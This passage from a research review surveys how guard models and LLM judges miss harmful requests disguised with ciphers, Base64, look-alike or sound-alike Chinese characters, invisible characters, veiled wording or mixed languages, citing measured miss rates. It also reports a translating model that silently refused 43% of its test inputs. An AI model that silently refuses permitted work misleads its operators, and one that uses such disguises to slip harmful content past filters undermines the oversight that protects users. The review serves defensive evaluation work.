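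Bassani and Sanchez attribute the failures to training. Most available guard models were trained on data derived from one large collection of conversations, which probably contained few ciphers. But Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no special training as a filter, also missed every harmful prompt in ROT13 and Morse code. A better instruction cut its miss rate on plain text from 13% to 2% but did not help with either cipher. Models of this size may be unable to read them.

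In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation more directly. They put 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics into 19 encodings and gave them to two guard models, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard, which is built on Mistral 7B. Neither blocked more than two of the 100 harmful requests in any true cipher. The researchers also asked the general models on which the guards are built to restate the encoded text. Llama-3.1-8B failed completely on 12 of the 19 encodings, and the tested version of Mistral 7B failed completely on 14. A guard model built on either one would need to learn those encodings from scratch before it could apply any rule to text written in them.

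For encodings that the general model can partly read, a miss is harder to explain. The guard model may have failed to detect the harmful content, or it may have detected it and still labelled the request "safe". Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these cases with a probe on the guard model's activations. They trained the probe to distinguish harmful from harmless plain text, then applied it unchanged to encoded text. When the probe detected harm but the guard model passed the request, they counted the harmful content as present in the model's activations even though the model had not flagged it.

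With one simple letter-shift cipher, the probe at first seemed to detect harm in 77% of the requests, while Llama Guard blocked none. But Llama-3.1-8B could not decode that cipher at all, so the researchers concluded that the probe was responding to surface features. For example, harmful and harmless requests in the collection differ in length, and encoding preserves much of that difference.

After applying stricter controls, Zhang and colleagues trusted the probe on only three encodings for Llama Guard, down from 17, and four for WildGuard, down from 12. The clearest remaining case was text with invisible characters between the letters. The guard models blocked most of these requests, but Llama Guard passed about eight in 100 in which the probe could still detect harmful content, and WildGuard passed about seven. More training on verdicts might fix such misses. The researchers drew no conclusion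 about what the guard models had recognised in true ciphers, because a simple probe may overlook information stored in a more complicated form.

Their finding about length also makes one of the Joint Research Centre's better results harder to interpret. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 26 harmful prompts in ROT13 but only three harmless ones. It may have deciphered a few words, or the two sets may have differed in length or another visible property that the cipher preserves.

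Two guard models of similar size can also react very differently to the same encoding. When Zhang and colleagues wrote the harmful requests in wide Latin letters, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 and WildGuard blocked none. An operator could remove this difference by normalizing the input with NFKC, without retraining either model.

A decoder can do the same for a known cipher. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that caught all 100 harmful prompts encoded in Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, after software decoded them.

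Newer and larger guard models still have trouble with enciphered requests. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 18 guard models on English and Chinese material and found that encoding the user's request, for example with Base64 or a letter-shift cipher, reduced performance more than any of nine other strategies. When the guard models judged chatbots' final answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 score was 86.1% overall but 35.2% where the request was encoded, and PolyGuard-8B's scores were 84.2% and 29.9%. These figures may overstate how hard it is for the guard models to read encoded text. A chatbot that cannot read a cipher will produce few harmful answers to it, and F1 tends to be low when few answers are harmful, because even a few false alarms then outweigh the correct ones.

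Reading the protected model's activations does not help if that model cannot interpret the text either. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 did little better than guessing on five ciphers, including one that replaced characters with numbers. The paper attributes this to the model's inability to interpret the ciphers. Such requests lie outside *G*, so the probe's failure matters little until the operator installs a more capable model.

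### Veiled and informal wording

Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32% of the requests rewritten in veiled language, more than with any other change except ciphers. The four Granite Guardian models missed between 3% and 9%, more than with any typing error or keyword disguise. Bassani and Sanchez did not test veiled versions of the harmless prompts, so the Granite models' low miss rates could mean that they recognize euphemisms well or that they tend to flag any evasive language.

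Oblakov and colleagues found a similar pattern with HiveTraceGuard-Pro. It missed 30.7% of requests rewritten in informal Russian, its highest miss rate, compared with 12.5% of those typed in the wrong keyboard layout. The model was trained on wrong-layout text but not on the informal rewriting, which may explain much of the difference. Neither a spelling corrector nor a table of look-alike characters would help with the informal requests, since every word may already be spelled correctly.

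### Larger models as judges

All the models in the Joint Research Centre study had fewer than 10 billion parameters. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested much more capable systems on a similar task. Five were general-purpose models acting as LLM judges: GLM 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The sixth was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for preset questions instead of generating text.

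Li and colleagues used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, which Zhang and colleagues also used. Every judge assessed each message for four kinds of concern, such as whether the user wanted help breaking the law, and rated the severity of the possible harm. Fixed thresholds turned these answers into a decision to pass the message, send it to a human reviewer, block it or direct the user to support. Anything other than a pass counted as flagged.

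When the requests were unaltered, the judges flagged 79% to 89% of the harmful ones. The LLM judges also flagged 9% to 17% of the harmless ones, and Jev flagged 27%. For the altered versions, the researchers counted only requests that the same judge had flagged in plain English and reported the share that now passed.

After translation into Chinese, 8% to 14% passed. The six judges' margins of uncertainty overlapped, so the test does not establish a ranking. Some of these passes may be due to chance, since the LLM judges changed about 5% to 9% of their decisions when given the same message again.

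The first version of this experiment gave a very different result because the language model that translated the requests had silently refused 43% of them. Jev appeared to pass 8% of the supposedly translated requests and the LLM judges 23% to 38%, presumably because many of the texts that reached them were no longer harmful requests. The gap between Jev and the judges disappeared when Li and colleagues retried the refusals until they had all 100 translations. Anyone who uses a language model to prepare test material therefore needs to check that it has produced what they asked for.

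The researchers also tried leetspeak, Base64, invisible spaces between characters and Cyrillic look-alikes. Jev passed 9% of the leetspeak requests and 10% of those in Base64, its highest rates among the four encodings. It was the only judge to pass none of the requests with look-alikes. Overall, neither Jev nor the LLM judges were more robust to these changes.

In another test, Li and colleagues surrounded the harmful requests with between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens of harmless text. At most 5% of the flagged requests passed, wherever the harmful part was placed. This is limited evidence that Jev resists padding, because padding is most likely to change a verdict when a request scores just above the threshold, and the experiment contained few such requests. Li and colleagues chose a second set of short, blunt requests that they expected to be borderline, but Jev rated them as even more clearly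 harmful than the JailbreakBench requests. The padding also stayed well within Jev's limit of 64,000 tokens, so it could not push the harmful part past that limit.

In one study, 10% of Base64 requests got through, while in the other, nearly all requests in Morse code did. Capability probably accounts for some of that difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to compare directly.

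- Bassani and Sanchez counted every harmful prompt that passed, while Li and colleagues left out requests that a judge had already missed in plain English. A judge that flagged 79 of 100 plain requests and passed 14% of those after translation would have let through 11 additional requests, on top of the 21 it had already missed.
- The prompts came from different collections, and the transformations overlapped only in part. Li and colleagues tested neither ROT13 nor Morse code.
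- Their policy sent a message to review if a judge gave one of the concerns a probability of just 35%. A guard model that must choose between "safe" and "unsafe" may pass the same message.
- Li and colleagues did not report how the judges treated encoded versions of the harmless requests. The Base64 version also included an instruction to decode the text, which a judge might find suspicious in itself. Some of the strong results could therefore come from flagging the form, as they did for Granite Guardian.

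Qwen3Guard allows a cleaner comparison of sizes, because Oblakov and colleagues gave all its versions the same Russian requests. The 8B version missed 15% of altered requests, compared with 21% for the 0.6B version. But it also missed fewer plain requests, and the alterations raised both versions' miss rates by seven percentage points. The larger model was therefore a better filter in general, but not noticeably better at handling these relatively mild alterations. Size may matter more for ciphers, since the smallest models cannot read them at all.

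### Limits of fixed prompts and fixed changes

A set of 100 prompts can reveal a large weakness but measures it only roughly. If the prompts were a random sample of harmful requests, Llama Guard's 22% miss rate on prompts without vowels would be compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 31%. Even a model that missed none of the 100 could have a true miss rate of 3%.

The requests in SimpleSafetyTests are also unusually easy to recognise. Four of the five guard models that Oblakov and colleagues ran on it caught 99% of the unaltered prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B was 91% accurate on public tests but only 34% on new prompts. Public prompts may have entered a model's training data, or may resemble that data more closely than new ones do. Bassani and Sanchez therefore treat their results as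 evidence of weaknesses and warn that a good score does not prove robustness. They withheld their altered prompts for safety reasons, so other teams cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

Most of the transformations in these studies followed a fixed rule, and a guard model can learn such a rule without learning to handle disguised text in general. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro had trained on Russian typed in the wrong keyboard layout, but a handful of letters were converted differently in the training examples and the test. It missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in that form. After the developers made the two conversions match and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. Because they changed more than the conversion, the mismatch may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a tester who uses the same conversion as the developer may get a result that does not hold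 for a slightly different keyboard.

Real messages are also less orderly. Bassani and Sanchez put one error into every keyword and none into any other word. A hurried person might make four errors in one word, use slang in the next and spell the rest correctly. Their results do not show whether such combinations are harder or easier for a filter than each change on its own.

The experiments with guard models and judges also did not establish what a protected model would have answered. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how much that matters, because it reports how often five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to disguised requests. None of the models gave harmful answers to requests in ROT13. The rate was at most 1.5% for Base64 and ranged from 0.5% to 9% for requests with the vowels removed.

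When a filter protects a small model, the disguise that gets past the filter more often may therefore be the less dangerous one. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 74% of harmful prompts in ROT13 and 22% of those with the vowels removed from their keywords, but the models in *Fail-Closed Alignment* gave harmful answers only to the requests with missing vowels. The answers alone do not show whether a model refused an enciphered request or failed to understand it.

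## Matched-pair experiments on look-alike characters

Writers can disguise Chinese text with look-alike characters in many ways, because most characters consist of smaller parts that can be separated or replaced. *SinoGlyphBench*, the September 2026 study that used twelve large models as LLM judges, measured the effect of such changes on 980 messages.

Wang and colleagues took the messages from three earlier collections of Chinese posts. They labelled each one as hostile to a social group, abusive in some other way, harmless, or too dependent on missing context to judge. The first two labels count as harmful, and flagging a message with either of the other labels as harmful is a false alarm. They altered messages of all four kinds, so the study includes pairs of harmless messages.

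### Two changes in three places

Suppose a customer of the pizzeria writes 加菠萝, "add pineapple". The first character, 加 ("add"), consists of 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). The first transformation splits it into those parts, giving 力口. The second replaces parts with similar symbols from other scripts, giving カロ, the Japanese letters pronounced "ka" and "ro". The two results look nearly identical on screen but have no character in common.

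Wang and colleagues also marked the few words that decided each message's label, such as an insult or the name of the group it targets. They altered only these decisive words, only the surrounding text, or both. In the pizzeria example, the decisive word is 菠萝 ("pineapple"). Splitting only that word gives 加艹波艹罗, splitting only the rest gives 力口菠萝, and splitting everything gives 力口艹波艹罗.

If the decisive words contained more alterable characters than the rest of a message, they might seem more important only because more characters had changed. The researchers therefore also selected a balanced subset of 157 messages with equal numbers of alterable characters in the decisive words and in the rest of the message.

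In each paired evaluation, one model judged the original and altered versions of a message under the same settings. Varying the message, model, transformation, scope, instructions and format produced 176,916 pairs, split evenly between the two transformations and among the three scopes.

| Change | Loss of accuracy | Originally correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
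| Surrounding text only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |
| Splitting, all scopes | 4.4 points | 76.8% |
| Symbols from other scripts, all scopes | 5.6 points | 74.6% |
| All pairs | 5.0 points | 75.7% |

The increases reported earlier, 6.1 percentage points in the miss rate and 4.7 in the false-alarm rate, are averages over all these pairs. Altering the decisive words lowers accuracy more than altering the rest because the verdict depends on them. A model that cannot recognize 加 (add) can still detect that the order mentions pineapple, but one that cannot recognize 菠萝 (pineapple) detects only a request to add something. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for the share of characters altered, the difference in lost accuracy between altering decisive words and altering other words shrank only from 2.0 to 1.8 points.

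Altering both the keyword and its context raised the miss rate by 12.5 points. Since the average increase across all three changes was 6.1 points, the two narrower changes must have added only about 5.8 points combined, less than altering both did. This is probably because a model can use readable context to reconstruct a damaged word, or a readable keyword to make sense of damaged context, but has neither when both are altered.

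False alarms followed a different pattern, rising by 5.1 points when only the decisive words changed and by 4.8 when only the surrounding text did. If misread keywords had caused most of them, the first increase should have been clearly larger. The models may instead have treated odd writing anywhere in a message as a sign of harm, much as the Granite Guardian models did with leetspeak.

The results imply that about 12 in 100 decisions changed from right to wrong and about 7 from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since the LLM judges that Li and colleagues tested also changed some decisions when given the same message twice. But chance affects original and altered messages alike, so it cannot easily explain why both kinds of error became more common.

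### What people could read and agree on

A test of disguised text needs evidence that people can still read the text. If nobody can tell that a jumble of strokes means "pineapple", the original message's label no longer applies, and a filter that passes the jumble has not made a mistake.

The 99.13% recognition rate in *SinoGlyphBench* came from two annotators, who each tried to identify 572 altered characters. For every character, at least one of them gave the right answer. They scored 100% on characters containing symbols from other scripts and 99.08% on split ones. These percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 characters contained symbols from other scripts, so the 100% score is based on a small sample. The test also doesn't show how easily people read whole sentences of altered characters.

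In a separate comparison of 200 pairs, annotators favoured the version with symbols from other scripts in 148 cases and the split version in 20. When the models received the messages as text, they handled the split version better. On the balanced subset, they kept 83.6% of their correct decisions after splitting and 76.2% after symbol substitution.

People agreed much less about the labels. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two annotators scored 0.33 on the 980 messages. A review against written guidelines later settled their disagreements, but the initial score shows that many messages had no obvious right answer.

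Disputed labels affect the study's absolute figures more than its comparisons. Before any alteration, the models gave the reference label to 89.4% of the harmless messages, 51.2% of the hostile ones and 29.6% of the abusive ones. Some of the errors were hostile messages labelled abusive, which a filter would block either way. Some "original" messages also already contained disguises added by the people who posted them. The rise of 6.1 points therefore measures the additional effect of the researchers' changes, and might have been different if all the messages had started in plain Chinese.

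### The same message as text and as a picture

Ten of the twelve models also accept images, so Wang and colleagues gave them the messages as pictures of text. This reversed the order of difficulty. The next table shows the share of correct decisions that models kept on the balanced subset when every alterable character was changed.

| Model | Text, split | Text, other scripts | Picture, split | Picture, other scripts |
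|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 71.2% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 55.9% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 58.2% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 57.6% | 52.5% |
| Average of all ten | 76.5% | 67.0% | 70.2% | 74.1% |

This is probably because text and pictures preserve different clues. As text, 力口 consists of two Chinese characters that a model has learned well, whereas カロ consists of codes for Japanese letters. A picture doesn't contain those codes, and カロ still looks nearly like 加. A model given a picture of 力口 still has to recognize that the two separate characters represent one.

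The reversal holds on average, but Intern-S1-Pro did better on the split characters in both formats. Using pictures improved results on one transformation but worsened them on the other. A warning in the instruction that the text might be disguised helped only slightly.

Results varied more between models than between transformations. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept more than 90% of its correct decisions in every column. Published model size predicted the results poorly. Intern-S2 Preview, with 35 billion parameters, kept far more of its correct decisions on altered text (82.0% after splitting and 66.3% after substitution) than Intern-S1-Pro, which has a trillion.

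A filter that accepts only text cannot use the visual clues. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text-only guard models on 300 messages, 100 of them harmful, sent through a channel the models could not read. They let all 300 through. A guard model that could read the channel separated harmful from harmless messages about as well as it did in ordinary text.

### Errors of reading, recovery and judgement

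A program located the first error in each response by comparing the model's transcription with the altered text, its statement of the intended message with the original text, and its label with the reference label.

At the study's main setting, a transcription passed if it was at least 85% similar to the altered text, measured by how many characters would have to change for the two to match. The stated message had to be at least 70% similar to the original. By these standards, 24.8% of responses failed at reading, 12.0% at recovering the message and 32.8% at judgement, while 30.4% passed every check.

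Failures of recovery and errors of judgement are not always easy to tell apart. In one published example, GPT-5.5 copied several split characters into its statement of the intended message without rejoining them. The copy was similar enough to the original to count as recovered, so the program recorded an error of judgement. A human reader might well have called it a failure of recovery.

An early mismatch did not always lead to a wrong label, either. A model can get several characters wrong and still extract enough of a message's meaning to label it correctly. The models labelled about 45% of the altered messages correctly, but only 30.4% of responses passed every check, so about four in ten responses with a reading or recovery error must have ended in the right label.

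These comparisons cover only what a model wrote, so they don't show how it reached its verdict. The model may transcribe a message correctly but base its verdict on something else, or interpret the message correctly but transcribe it inaccurately. To test whether misreading caused a wrong verdict, an experimenter could give the model a correct transcription and see whether the verdict changes.

### Look-alike and invisible letters in alphabetic scripts

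For English, the direct evidence on content filters comes mainly from the smaller tests described earlier. In those tests, guard models blocked most requests containing invisible characters, and the commercial judge Jev passed none containing Cyrillic look-alikes. Two studies from October 2026 tested the same changes on AI-text detectors and show how such characters can affect a classifier. These detectors estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text, so their error rates do not carry over to content filters.

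*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) replaced a growing share of the letters in machine-written texts with look-alikes. The detector, based on the language model RoBERTa, had recognised all the original texts as machine-written. It missed 13% when one letter in 20 was replaced, or about 15 letters per text, and 41% when one in five was replaced. Raising the share to 30% had no further effect. Testing only the highest rate would not have shown how many texts the detector misses when only a few letters are replaced.

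*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) altered human-written as well as machine-written texts, and found that invisible characters can cause the opposite error. One detector wrongly identified 98.5% of the human texts as machine-written when they contained invisible characters, but only 1.0% after the characters were removed, so the insertions had caused nearly all of the errors. A test using only machine-written text could not have revealed these errors.

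### Characters that sound alike

Chinese writers also disguise words by sound. The word for "pineapple", 菠萝, is pronounced *bōluó*, and so is 玻螺, which combines characters from the words for "glass" and "snail". Both are ordinary Chinese characters, so normalisation does not change them and a table of look-alikes does not connect them with 菠萝. A filter has to use the characters' pronunciation to infer that the writer meant a different word.

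In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 4,582 sentences, about half of them offensive, and replaced 30% of the characters in each with sound-alikes. They chose 30% because higher shares made the sentences hard for people to understand. GPT-4o did best among the models tested, but its F1 score, averaged over offensive and inoffensive sentences, fell from 0.796 to 0.727.

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared sound-alikes with other disguises in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*. They altered the offensive words in about 2,500 sentences and asked nine models to judge each version. The miss rates below are for four of the models, with the instruction in Chinese.

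| Form of the offensive words | o3-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 19% | 17% | 9% |
| Traditional characters | 8% | 6% | 18% | 5% |
| Look-alike characters | 32% | 33% | 40% | 14% |
| Split characters | 33% | 26% | 44% | 17% |
| Initial letters of the pronunciation | 43% | 44% | 58% | 21% |
| Sound-alike characters | 51% | 51% | 61% | 32% |

Sound-alikes caused the most misses in all four models, although annotators rated their readability at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.7 for look-alikes and 3.5 for split characters. The language of the instruction also mattered. With an English instruction, GPT-4o missed 79% of the sentences containing sound-alikes.

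GPT-4o missed fewer offensive sentences when they were converted to traditional characters, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, than in their original form. The researchers altered only offensive sentences, so the test cannot show whether GPT-4o understood the converted sentences better or was just more likely to flag anything in traditional characters.

Yang and colleagues generated their disguises by program, but people are more inventive. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, therefore collected 500 real posts from the Chinese social network RedNote that used sound-alike characters, letters or digits, such as "88" (*bābā*) for "bye-bye". Half were offensive. The others were mostly wordplay or typing errors, so they can serve as examples of harmless disguised text.

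The model with the highest F1 score, o3-mini, missed 114 of the 250 offensive posts and flagged 19 of the 250 harmless ones. GPT-4o missed 141 offensive posts and flagged six harmless ones. Neither model treated every unusual spelling as an offence, so the main problem was failing to recognise the hidden words. But Guo and colleagues had no plain versions of the posts for comparison, so they cannot say how many misses the disguise caused.

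Posts that replaced one Chinese character with another were the hardest for the models. Qwen2.5-32B's F1 score was 0.528 on these posts and 0.832 on posts that spelled the words in Latin letters. Latin letters at least show that something is missing, while a sound-alike character can produce a sentence that makes sense on its own. For example, one insult in the collection reads literally as a remark about a building sheltered from the wind.

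Asking the models to reason step by step increased their misses, from 141 to 157 for GPT-4o and from 104 to 132 for Qwen2.5-72B. In the maths tests by Zhuo and colleagues, writing out a cleaned-up problem helped because the model restored the original text. With the remark about the building, GPT-4o instead analysed the literal meaning, found nothing offensive and passed the post.

Blocking every sound-alike spelling would also block a good deal of ordinary speech. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) describes how customers use such spellings in online reviews to criticise a business without being detected. Blocking "newspaper eat", for example, would remove a complaint about the food.

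## Comparisons across languages and mixed-language messages

Guard models usually make more errors in other languages than in English, and tend to do worst in languages with little text online. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap by running four guard models on three English test sets and on Google Translate versions of them in eight languages. The paper grouped these languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Chinese, German and Russian counted as high-resource, Arabic, Korean and Indonesian as medium-resource, and Bangla and Swahili as low-resource.

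The results are F1 scores, which combine two rates. Recall, *R*, is the share of harmful texts that a filter flags, or one minus the miss rate. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. The formula is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose ten customers order pineapple, and the pizzeria's filter flags six of those orders and two mushroom orders. Precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10, and F1 is about 67%.

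The table gives the F1 scores of Aegis-Defensive, a version of Llama Guard with additional training.

| Test set | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 85.0% | 82.6% | 77.9% | 66.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.3% | 63.9% | 61.0% | 52.2% |
| ToxicChat | 63.8% | 53.7% | 45.0% | 23.1% |

False alarms, rather than missed harm, may account for much of the drop on ToxicChat. ToxicChat contains real conversations, most of them harmless, so a filter that flags too much loses precision quickly. Yang and colleagues found that Aegis-Defensive flagged many harmless texts in low-resource languages. XSafety contains only harmful requests, so flagging more texts could only raise the model's score there, and its F1 rose from 67.6% in English to 73.1% in other languages.

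The other guard models' scores dropped by very different amounts outside English. MD-Judge, built on Mistral 7B, scored 92.1% in English on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts, but only 43.1% in other languages. Llama Guard 3, which supports several languages, fell from 49.4% to 45.3%. Its drop was much smaller, but its English score was so low that it finished only about two points ahead of MD-Judge in other languages.

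The filter's written policy sometimes affected its score more than the language did. Replacing Llama Guard 2's standard definitions of harm with definitions suited to RTP-LX raised its F1 in non-English languages from 35.8% to 51.8%. Under the standard definitions, the gap between English and the other languages was only 4.5 points.

### Guard models trained in many languages

Newer guard models have closed most of the gap in widely used languages. Two of the best known are Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard. PolyGuard's developers trained it for 17 languages and published a multilingual test. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists guard models' F1 scores on the part of that test where they judge chatbots' answers. "Other" combines the test's less common languages, and the Qwen3Guard scores come from its strict setting.

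| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.7% | 62.8% | 62.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.4% | 56.0% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| WildGuard 7B | 74.5% | 70.8% | 44.4% | 58.8% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 77.7% | 70.4% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 75.7% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 78.4% | 76.6% | 77.2% | 77.0% |

WildGuard scored 30 points lower in Arabic than in English, while the smallest Qwen3Guard, with less than a tenth as many parameters, scored no lower. Model size alone therefore cannot explain WildGuard's drop.

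*CultureGuard* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the difference comes from training data. It compares two Nvidia guard models built on the same general model. The one trained on English safety examples averaged 64.2% across the test languages, and the one trained on multilingual examples averaged 81.7%. The English-trained model still did better than chance, so some of what it learned in English carried over.

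A high average score can hide poor performance in some languages, though. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that PolyGuard scored 88.9% in English and 85.7% in the "other" group on the prompts in PolyGuard's own test. On a different test, it scored 87.5% in English but 76.6% in the "other" group. A test built by a model's developers is likely to cover the languages and kinds of text they trained it on.

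Which model ranks first also depends on the test. In *PGuard* (2026), PolyGuard leads on PolyGuard's prompts with 86.9%, while Qwen3Guard 8B leads on RTP-LX with 87.7%. Developers' own averages also need careful reading. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calculates the model's English averages from whichever setting, strict or loose, did better on each test, but an operator has to choose one setting before knowing which messages will arrive.

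### Refusals by the chatbots themselves

The model behind a filter can also refuse harmful requests, but it may be weak in different languages from the filter. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied models' own refusals, with no separate filter. They used 315 harmful prompts from MultiJail, each available in ten languages, and tested 16 models at up to four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses.

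Counting the harmful answers in each language does not identify their cause, so the researchers applied item response theory, which exam boards use to separate students' ability from the difficulty of questions.

Imagine an exam that students sit in ten languages. A student may do badly because she is weak, because the question is hard for everyone, or because exams in that language are harder throughout. One question may also be unusually hard in one language, perhaps because the translator garbled it. With enough students, questions and languages, a statistician can estimate each of these effects. In the study the students are model configurations, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe answer counts as correct. The formula is

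*P*(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is a model's general tendency to answer safely, and δ adjusts it for one language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. σ turns any number into a probability, and α sets how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

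Suppose α is 1, δ is 0, a model's θ is 2 and a prompt's β is 0.5. In English, θ minus β is 1.5, which gives an 82% chance of a safe answer. If Swahili has a γ of 0.3, the chance falls to 77%. If this prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in Swahili, the chance falls to 43%, although the model still handles most Swahili prompts well.

The data alone cannot fully separate γ from τ. Adding one point to γ for Swahili and subtracting one from every Swahili τ would leave all the predictions unchanged. To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ are small.

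In simulated data, the method for choosing anchors worked well when some prompts became harder in other languages and an equal number became easier. When half the prompts became harder and none easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were prompts whose difficulty had changed, which is worse than choosing at random. Under conditions resembling the real data, that share was between 2.5% and 27%.

Surprisingly, in 22 of the 61 configurations, the model gave harmful answers more often in English than in any other language. This result does not depend on the estimates above. The 22 included all 16 Grok configurations, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were harmful in English and 12.3% in Bangla. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern, with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

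Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so the 22 of 61 that did worst in English are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be. With one configuration per model, six of the 16 models did worst in English. On a second collection, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but these included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than the first 22. A model's worst language therefore depends partly on the prompts.

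Answers also varied more between repetitions in the low-resource languages. One answer per prompt is a less reliable measure there than in English.

These figures don't measure how often a content filter misses harmful text, because the experiment didn't include a filter. They can still help an operator choose which combinations of filter, model and language to test. A filter that works best in English is strongest in the language where the Grok models failed most often. If the same filter is paired with a GPT model, it may be weakest in Swahili, where the model's own refusals are also weak.

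### Mixing languages within one message

Bilingual writers follow patterns when they switch languages. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the matrix language, which supplies a sentence's grammar, from the embedded language, which supplies some of its words. In "Quiero extra cheese en mi pizza", Spanish is the matrix language and English is embedded. Writers tend to switch where the two languages have the same word order, and rarely between the root of a word and its ending.

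The first tests of guard models on mixed-language text did not reflect these patterns. Yang and colleagues used MultiJail prompts that another team had mixed using GPT-4, which blended several languages into a single message in a way few people do. The table compares F1 scores on the English prompts, their translations and the mixed versions.

| Guard model | English | Translated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
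| Aegis-Defensive | 94.5% | 83.8% | 86.3% |
| MD-Judge | 92.3% | 37.1% | 49.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.3% | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.2% | 76.7% | 75.3% |

Every MultiJail prompt counts as harmful, so precision is 100% and each F1 score can be converted to a miss rate. MD-Judge missed about 14% of the English prompts, 77% of the translated ones and 67% of the mixed-language ones. Llama Guard 3 missed about 33%, 38% and 40%, respectively.

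Mixing languages and translating fully had almost the same effect on the two Llama Guard models. MD-Judge and Aegis-Defensive did better on the mixtures than on full translations, probably because the mixtures still contained some English. These scores are not evidence that mixing adds much difficulty beyond that of the languages involved.

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result with milder mixtures of two languages. The team collected 10,245 Bangla prompts, set 2,049 aside for testing and produced three versions of each. One stayed in Bangla script. In the mixed version, software replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu translations. In the romanised version, a language model rewrote the prompt in Latin letters, keeping the same words in the same order.

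The next table gives the share of 1,351 offensive or harmful test prompts that each model labelled safe. The first three columns of figures are for guard models and the rest for LLM judges. IndicGuard was built for ten languages of the Indian subcontinent.

| Form of the prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | IndicGuard 4B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma 4 31B | Command A+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
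| Bangla script | 57.3% | 32.7% | 30.3% | 35.8% | 47.4% | 49.2% |
| Mixed | 60.1% | 35.2% | 32.3% | 37.7% | 47.3% | 57.9% |
| Romanised | 51.8% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 87.8% |

Mixing languages raised the guard models' miss rates by only two to three percentage points, though individual verdicts were less stable than these averages suggest. All six LLM judges in the study flagged one severe request in Bangla script, but five of them labelled its mixed-language version safe. Such examples make mixing look more dangerous than it was on average, because it also corrected some verdicts. It turned 3.6% of Gemma's decisions from right to wrong and 3.4% from wrong to right.

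How densely a message mixed languages also made little difference. The judges lost between 1.5 and 2.0 points of accuracy across the different shares of replaced words, and the loss was similar whether the new words were English, Hindi or Urdu. But the software aimed to replace between 35% and 50% of the words it could match with a translation, so the results do not show what happens when a writer changes just one word or nearly all of them.

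They also don't show which switched words do the most damage, because the software picked words at random. "Quiero pineapple en mi pizza" leaves the pizzeria's banned word in English, while "I want piña on my pizza" translates only that word. The second message gets past an English word list even though it contains less Spanish. *SinoGlyphBench* found that altering a message's decisive words did more harm than altering the words around them. A test could show whether language switches follow the same pattern by translating only the decisive words, then only the rest.

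### Writing the same words in another script

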